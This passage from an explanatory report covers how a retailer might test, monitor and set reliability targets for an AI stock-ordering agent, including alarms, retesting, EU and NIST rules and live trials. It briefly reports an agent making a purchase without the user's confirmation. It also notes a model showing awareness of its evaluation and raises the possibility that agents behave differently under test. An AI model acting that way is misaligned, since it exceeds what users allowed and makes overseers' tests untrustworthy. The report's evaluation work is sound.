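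A simple alarm can catch a decline in quality. If 1% of orders are normally wrong, the retailer can expect about 2.5 mistakes among 250 orders a week. An alarm set at seven or more mistakes a week would go off by chance about once in 70 weeks. If the error rate rose to 3%, the alarm would have a 62% chance of going off each week, so it would usually go off within two weeks. However, an excessive order may not look wrong until the goods fail to sell. Earlier signs include orders far from the formula's suggestion, repeated messages to one supplier, and days without any orders.

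Incidents should be counted relative to how much a system is used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving test cars in California, where companies report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 of these events and Zoox only 58, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times Waymo's. Waymo's rate also appeared to fall by 2% a month, but the number of events varied more than it would have if they were independent. After a correction for this, the decline was too uncertain to count as progress. The retailer should likewise record a stock agent's errors per order and be cautious about concluding from a few good months that the agent has improved.

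This evidence applies only to the configuration tested. Pan and colleagues write that it may no longer hold after a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow, and that operators should document the change and retest whatever it affects. A new date format in one supplier's price list might require only the input tests. A new model requires repeating every test, including the 718 months. Even a well-meant edit can do harm. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* reports experiments in which additions to a prompt improved some kinds of performance and worsened others.

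An agent that keeps notes also changes without anyone editing it. After six months, it may follow a rule it wrote for itself in week 2. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each retained change that a system makes to itself as a new version, with its own record and tests. Retesting after every note would be impractical, but the retailer could copy the agent's notes each month and start the simulation with them.

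### How reliable is enough

An agent that is always right is also always consistent, so some people expect that separate measures of reliability may become redundant as accuracy rises. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but consider current models far from it. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that unpredictable errors stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

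They also admit that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their expectation is reasonable, but their data can't confirm it.

For the retailer's 1,000 orders a month, the range covers very different situations:

| Accuracy per order | Wrong orders | Test orders without error needed to show it |
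|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 a month | about 300 |
| 99.9% | 1 a month | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10 months | about 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 8 years | about 300,000 |

The right level for a firm depends on what a wrong order costs. If a wrong order costs 50 dollars on average and never much more, 99% accuracy means a loss of 500 dollars a month, which is less than it would cost to have the buyer check every order. But if one wrong order in 1,000 causes the intolerable loss, 99% accuracy would lead to that loss about once in eight years, more often than the retailer's limit of once in 20 years. The retailer could meet the limit by raising accuracy to about 99.6%, or by keeping it at 99% and using caps and reviews so that at most one wrong order in 2,400 causes that loss. The second option is often easier to achieve and to prove.

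Rabanser and colleagues also want requirements to rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably in the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. Reversibility matters as well, and Pan and colleagues would block irreversible actions until the controls have proved themselves in the field. The retailer could combine the two principles like this:

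| What the agent may do | Can the retailer undo it? | What the retailer should require |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest orders to the buyer | Yes, before anything happens | A lower average cost than the formula, and a buyer who catches planted errors |
| Send orders with a day to cancel | Mostly | Passed fault and wording tests, and a daily check of the largest orders |
| Send final orders | No | All the limits, a successful live trial and caps for each product |
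| Pay a new supplier or change bank details | No | Confirmation by a person every time |

Human review alone doesn't make the suggestions safe, because a buyer who has approved 900 good ones may stop reading them. The retailer can measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the list and counting how many the buyer rejects.

### Rules and standards

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. An agent that reorders stock would probably fall outside this category. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers can use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this.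 Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it.

The article sets no numerical threshold. It doesn't say whether "consistently" refers to repeated runs or only to performance over time, and it doesn't explicitly require providers to publish the variation between runs or the worst result. A provider could perhaps comply by declaring an average. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods that would fill such gaps. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to *Article 15* on a website that reproduces the Act.

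The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risks, which Pan and colleagues summarise. Organisations that follow it assign responsibility, describe the context of use, measure performance and act on the results. NIST's 2026 draft TEVV-Athlon framework divides an evaluation into setting objectives, building tests for the context of use, taking measurements and questioning the evidence. The retailer's procedure would fit this outline. Pan and colleagues stress that a framework can guide the work, but only measurements of the exact system in use can support a claim about its reliability.

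A firm can be responsible under existing law even where no AI rule applies. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada customer who bought a full-price ticket after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount later. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

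There is little public evidence on how agents perform in firms. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI, but this doesn't show what anyone tests. Pan and colleagues found no public field dataset that records agents' failures along with how much work they did and which version was running. Companies usually keep such data private. Without it, nobody can check how well simulated failure rates predict real ones.

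### Where simulation fails to predict operation

Pan and colleagues note that most recent agent studies use simulated tasks or constructed faults, so field observations still have to confirm the mechanisms those studies found. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of several public failures, including a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. They argue from hindsight, matching each known incident to a measure. Before the incident, a tester would have had to think of checking for that particular purchase.

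Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. A model that suspects a simulation might take risks it would avoid with real money, or follow rules more carefully because it expects someone to check. Realistic emails and prices make recognition harder but may not prevent it.

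Other people also react to a real agent. A supplier who notices that the agent always accepts the first price will raise it, and a fraudster who finds a message that works will send it again. In a simulation, suppliers follow the tester's script or model. The retailer can add a trick to the simulation after seeing it once, but by then the trick has usually cost the retailer money.

The small live trial is one direct check of the simulator. Before the trial starts, the retailer can record the range that contains 90% of simulated monthly costs. If the simulation is accurate and the months are independent, there is less than a 2% chance that three or more of the first six months will fall outside that range, so this result would be good reason to stop and correct the simulator. Six months inside the range would support the simulator's estimates for ordinary trading, but would hardly test its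 estimate of a loss expected once in 20 years.
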